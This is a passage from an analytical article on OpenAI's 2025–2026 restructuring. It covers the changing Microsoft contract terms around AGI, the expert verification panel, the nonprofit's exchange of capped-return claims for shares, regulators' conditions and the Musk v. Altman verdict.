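OpenAI was counting on a $40 billion investment from the Japanese technology group SoftBank, half of which depended on the restructuring and the removal of the return caps. Sherwood News reports that OpenAI risked losing that $20 billion if it did not complete these changes by the end of the year.

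OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval, which it had not secured by mid-2025. Landymore reports that OpenAI was considering an antitrust suit against Microsoft, its largest backer. Microsoft was "fighting hard" to stop OpenAI from limiting its access to future technology once AGI arrived, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get*.

OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed about how close OpenAI was to AGI. Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal and Ars Technica, describes OpenAI's executives as believing they were close to declaring it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told a podcast in February that "us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says there is an 'overbuild' of AI systems*. He preferred to look at the economy.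 The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* reports that he took developed countries' growth of about 2% a year as evidence that AI had not yet transformed them.

Nadella had a point, since a company that gains from a finding should not be the only judge of it. But he was also defending the interests of Microsoft, which would have kept its rights for much longer under a test based on economic growth.

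An unpublished OpenAI paper called "Five Levels of AGI" complicated the talks and, according to TMCnet, was reportedly at the centre of them. OpenAI had already outlined a five-level scale in July 2024, presumably an earlier version of the same idea. Its fourth level is AI that helps with inventions, and its fifth is AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Fortune (2024) asked which level would count as AGI.

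A scale like this helps researchers describe gradual progress, but the contract needed a single moment at which Microsoft's rights would change. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI while the company's own researchers placed its best system at the third level, Microsoft could have cited the paper to dispute the declaration. The paper would have helped OpenAI instead if it had identified AGI with a lower level.

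### The agreement of October 2025

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft announced its support for OpenAI's restructuring, and the two companies published new terms for their partnership. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI agreed to the changes in Microsoft's favour in exchange for that support.

Most importantly, the new agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The 2019 agreement had excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence. Under the new one, a finding of AGI could no longer cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's latest models.

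A finding would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models. That access would have ended after 2030 even without a finding.

The companies' narrow definition of research included models that OpenAI built only for internal use, but not the architecture, weights or fine-tuning code of other models. Microsoft kept its rights to those. If the panel had verified AGI in 2027, Microsoft could therefore have kept using OpenAI's new models through 2032, but OpenAI would no longer have had to explain how it developed them.

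Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was probably the most valuable term that still depended on the panel's decision. With annual sales of $20 billion and a share of roughly 20%, the company would have saved about $4 billion a year once the panel agreed that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

OpenAI gained more freedom to work with other companies. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft kept some of its cloud exclusivity, although Fortune (2025) reported that it had given this up. OpenAI could offer some products on any cloud, but the programming interface that other companies use to build its models into their software had to stay on Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers.

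Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which the old contract had reportedly prohibited until 2030. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies did not publish the thresholds, but described them as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. A compute limit is much easier to check than a ban on research that might lead to AGI.

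### A panel without published rules

OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. This improved on leaving the decision to OpenAI's own board.

The companies did not explain how the panel would work. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* points out that they named no members, published no criteria and gave no clear definition of AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also calls the panel's definition unclear.

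These gaps left room for much of the old dispute. Since experts disagree about what AGI is, each company would want to choose experts who shared its view. A contract can address this by having each side appoint one panel member and those two choose a third, but it also has to define AGI. The private agreement may have done both, but outsiders could not tell.

The panel also had no announced power to act unless OpenAI first declared that it had built AGI. This had little effect on how the money was divided, because OpenAI had a financial reason to make the declaration. It would matter more to members of the public who wanted an independent body to decide whether a company had built AGI without disclosing it.

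### From capped returns to ordinary shares

On the same day, OpenAI completed its recapitalisation. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Investors, employees and the Foundation now held ordinary shares, whose value rises with the company's and has no upper limit.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5% without dilution from OpenAI's recent funding rounds.

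The recapitalisation also undermined the $100 billion profit test, because without caps there was no maximum return for early investors. The companies did not mention the test when they announced the new terms, so it is not publicly known whether they formally removed it or left it without a threshold.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which created a new economic milestone clause. It will receive additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold when the 15-year warrant expires in 2040. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation will get.

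A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 16.6% a year. To reach it without issuing new shares, OpenAI would have to be worth about $5 trillion. It will almost certainly issue many, so its total value would have to be higher. The company's valuation had reached $852 billion by March 2026, about 70% more than in October, but part of that increase was new investors' money, which does not raise the share price.

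OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Warrant holders often take their gain in shares instead of paying the set price in cash. Suppose the warrant covers 100 million shares and each was worth $100 in October 2025, so the set price is $1,000.

| Share price in 2040 | Gain on 100 million shares | New shares for the Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| $900 | none | none |
| $1,250 | $25 billion | 20 million |
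| $2,000 | $100 billion | 50 million |

OpenAI's wording suggests that only the final share price counts. Under that reading, the Foundation would receive nothing from the warrant if the shares reached $1,500 in 2035 but fell to $900 by 2040. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the warrant uses an average price, as Tesla's award to Musk does.

### What the nonprofit gave up

Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received whatever OpenAI ever distributed to its owners beyond the combined caps of investors and employees, or nothing if distributions never exceeded those caps. With 26% of the shares, it receives 26% of all distributions.

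The two claims are equal when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74. This break-even point is about $135 billion if the caps added up to $100 billion, and about $405 billion if they added up to $300 billion. The nonprofit does better with shares if V is below the break-even point, and would have done better under the caps if V is above it.

| Total distributed (V) | Nonprofit's claim with caps of $100 billion | Nonprofit's claim with caps of $300 billion | Nonprofit's claim with 26% of shares |
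|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $0 | $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $0 | $35 billion |
| $405 billion | $305 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Both totals for the caps are illustrations. The lower total matches the reported figure for the earliest investors in 2023. The total would have grown as later investors joined. If the reported 20% annual increases had gone ahead, six of them would have raised $100 billion to about $300 billion.

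OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it made the change. If it eventually distributed exactly that amount, the nonprofit would have exchanged a claim worth $400 billion or $200 billion, depending on the caps, for one worth $130 billion. Thezvi makes a similar complaint in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion.

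But a valuation is an average over very different futures, which makes the old claim look even better. Suppose OpenAI has an 80% chance of distributing $50 billion and a 20% chance of distributing $2.3 trillion, which still averages $500 billion. With caps of $300 billion, the nonprofit would most likely have received nothing, but it had a 20% chance of $2 trillion, so its claim was worth $400 billion on average. The new shares would pay $13 billion in the likely case and $598 billion in the unlikely one, or $130 billion on average.

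The nonprofit's old claim was therefore a bet on extraordinary success, which OpenAI told the public to expect in 2019. Its new claim is safer but gives it a much smaller share of the profits from AGI.

This simple model leaves out several things that could change the result:

- New investors will reduce the Foundation's percentage. At 20%, the break-even point with caps of $100 billion would fall from $135 billion to $125 billion. Under the old structure, new investors would have added their own caps to the total.
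- The old payouts had an order. Siegler describes Microsoft's right to 75% of profits at first and 49% later, so the nonprofit might not have had to wait until every investor had reached its cap.
- The warrant increases the new claim, but only at very high share prices and by an unknown amount.
- Money received sooner is worth more, and the Foundation can sell shares before OpenAI makes a profit.
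- The structure itself may affect how much OpenAI earns.

OpenAI's case for the change relies mostly on the last two. Taylor (2025), the chair of its board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation announced that it would initially commit $25 billion to health research and protecting society from AI's risks. Under the caps, it might have waited decades for that much money, and some of those risks would have arisen before then. OpenAI also argues that ordinary shares help it raise capital and attract staff.

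The argument about timing is good, although $25 billion is less than a fifth of the shares' paper value, and a foundation cannot quickly sell such a large stake in an unlisted company. The argument about growth works only if the growth is large. If OpenAI would have distributed $1 trillion under caps of $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received $700 billion. For the nonprofit to get as much from 26% of the shares, OpenAI would have to distribute about $2.7 trillion. But if OpenAI could not have raised enough money to survive with the caps in place, the nonprofit's old claim might have been worth nothing.

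Attorney General Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser, and her review aimed in part to ensure that the nonprofit received fair financial treatment. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed the day before the recapitalisation, made Bonta's agreement conditional on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Neither attorney general's office included an estimate of the old claim's value in these documents, so outsiders cannot check how it compares with what the nonprofit received.

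### The amendment of April 2026

The arrangement with the expert panel lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced that OpenAI would continue to pay a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage would stay the same, but the total would be capped.

Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 but lost its exclusive rights immediately, with no need for a finding of AGI. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider, including Amazon, which had agreed to invest in OpenAI two months earlier. Microsoft would also stop sharing its revenue with OpenAI.

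| | Reported terms before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's access to new models | Through 2030, unless OpenAI's board found AGI sooner | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until sufficient AGI | Until AGI | None |
| Access to research methods | Not separately reported | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
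| OpenAI's revenue payments | About 20% of revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total limit |
| Who would decide on AGI | OpenAI's board, with a role for Microsoft in sufficient AGI | OpenAI, then the expert panel | Not mentioned |

Willison reads the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. They are clearly right about payments, exclusivity and access to models, but Microsoft's rights to research methods are less certain. In October these rights depended partly on the panel, and the companies did not mention them in April. The companies may have dropped the term, or it may still be in force but matter little in practice, since the rights would have ended after 2030 anyway.

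Both companies gave up the chance of a better outcome in exchange for certainty. OpenAI could no longer stop paying by achieving AGI in 2027, but it no longer risked paying indefinitely if the panel refused to verify a declaration of AGI. Microsoft would receive its share until 2030 or until the payments reached the limit, whichever came first, whether or not OpenAI achieved AGI.

The companies did not publish that limit. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* cites a report by The Information that put it at $38 billion. If OpenAI pays 20% of its revenue, it will reach the limit after $190 billion in sales. The limit is an economic milestone clause that is very simple to apply, because the companies only have to add up the payments.

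AI Magazine reports that the limit would save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030, while PitchBook (2026) gives a range of $70 billion to $97 billion. These estimates assume very fast growth. The higher saving plus the $38 billion limit comes to $135 billion, and OpenAI would need total sales of $675 billion to owe that much without the limit. The lower saving implies sales of $540 billion. PitchBook puts OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 at $5.7 billion. If quarterly sales stayed at that level until the end of 2030, OpenAI would pay about $22 billion from April 2026 onwards, and the limit might save it nothing.

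The limit still matters to investors, who are buying shares in the hope of that growth. PitchBook calculates that OpenAI lost nearly $7 billion in the same quarter and thinks only the limit makes it possible to forecast positive cash flow for the company.

A stock-market listing could make more of the contract public. *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a 'Risk Factor' Ahead of Potential IPO* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports that OpenAI, in a prospectus-like document for investors, described Microsoft as responsible for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" and named its close ties with Microsoft as a risk. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission but had not decided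 when to list. The regulator can ask questions about a confidential draft before the public sees it, so the $38 billion figure still depends on press reports.

### Amending away a public safeguard

OpenAI had presented the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licence as a way to make sure AGI benefited everyone, and had described the return caps similarly. Yet it removed both within six months by agreement with the companies and people who stood to gain, while the public, which was not a party to the contract, had no vote.

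This is a general weakness of private contracts as public safeguards. The two parties can normally change any term they both dislike, even one they added for someone else's benefit. They are most likely to change it when it is about to become expensive, which is also when the public has most reason to want it. OpenAI used the value of the AGI exception to obtain approval for its own restructuring, offering Microsoft permanent relief from the exception in return.

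The nonprofit's board was supposed to protect the mission in such negotiations. But under the new structure, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, so they were responsible for both the nonprofit's side of a bargain and the company's. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promised that a second director would leave the company's board within a year.

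The best reply is that the attorneys general represented the public and used their power to block the deal as leverage. Before agreeing not to object, they secured several commitments from OpenAI. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. Kolter's committee can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

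Some of these powers do more for safety than the AGI clause did, because a declaration of AGI would have changed Microsoft's commercial rights but would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model. Not For Private Gain had campaigned against OpenAI's original proposal, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and calls the result a substantial improvement, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) also reported that experts and advocates still had concerns.

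The attorneys general did not save the thresholds themselves, however. Neither the Delaware announcement nor the California memorandum mentions the AGI clause or Microsoft's licence. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a reduction in the Foundation's special rights, including its right to appoint directors;
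- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The list does not include later changes to the Foundation's warrant or new contracts with Microsoft. OpenAI could therefore agree to the April 2026 amendment without giving this notice, even though the amendment ended the expert panel's role in deciding how long Microsoft received payments. Delaware asked for advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, which would not obviously include a commercial agreement.

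Notice is also weaker than a right to refuse. It gives the attorney general three weeks to study a proposal, with experts the nonprofit must pay, and then to negotiate or go to court. The memorandum itself is better protected, because OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent. Microsoft and OpenAI could not have removed the AGI exception on their own if it had been part of a similar agreement.

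Amending a clause can sometimes be good for the public. The old exception would have let OpenAI's board cut off Microsoft based on a definition that nobody could apply with confidence, and a long lawsuit over AGI might have distracted both companies from using it safely. By ending Microsoft's exclusive rights, the April terms also served part of the original aim of keeping AGI out of a single partner's hands. In exchange, OpenAI gave up the right to withhold AGI from Microsoft before 2033. If amendments had required outside consent, the companies could still have fixed the clause's faults, but they would have had to explain to someone else why the public would be better off.

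### What the Musk v. Altman verdict decided

Elon Musk's lawsuit was another way someone outside the negotiations might have reversed the changes. His central claim was that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust. He sought up to $150 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of both men, and an end to the for-profit structure. Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that this would have meant unwinding the 2025 restructuring.

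On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She found "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the verdict, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

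Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He filed in 2024. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. Musk argued that he did not understand the extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. The jurors concluded that any harm to him occurred before the cut-off dates.

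The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. It also left open whether Musk's $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust and whether the move to a for-profit business breached such a trust. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the donations came with no conditions, so there was no trust for him to enforce. Bloomberg Law describes the core claims as untested.

The jury also did not decide whether OpenAI treated its nonprofit fairly when it removed the caps in October 2025, more than a year after Musk sued. Nor did the jurors need to interpret the definition of AGI in the 2019 contract.

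Musk said he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. To revive his main case, he would first have to persuade the judges that he sued in time, and would probably then need another trial on whether a trust existed. The California attorney general's power to act does not depend on the outcome. Bonta relied on information from OpenAI when he agreed not to object to the recapitalisation, and the memorandum reserves all his rights.
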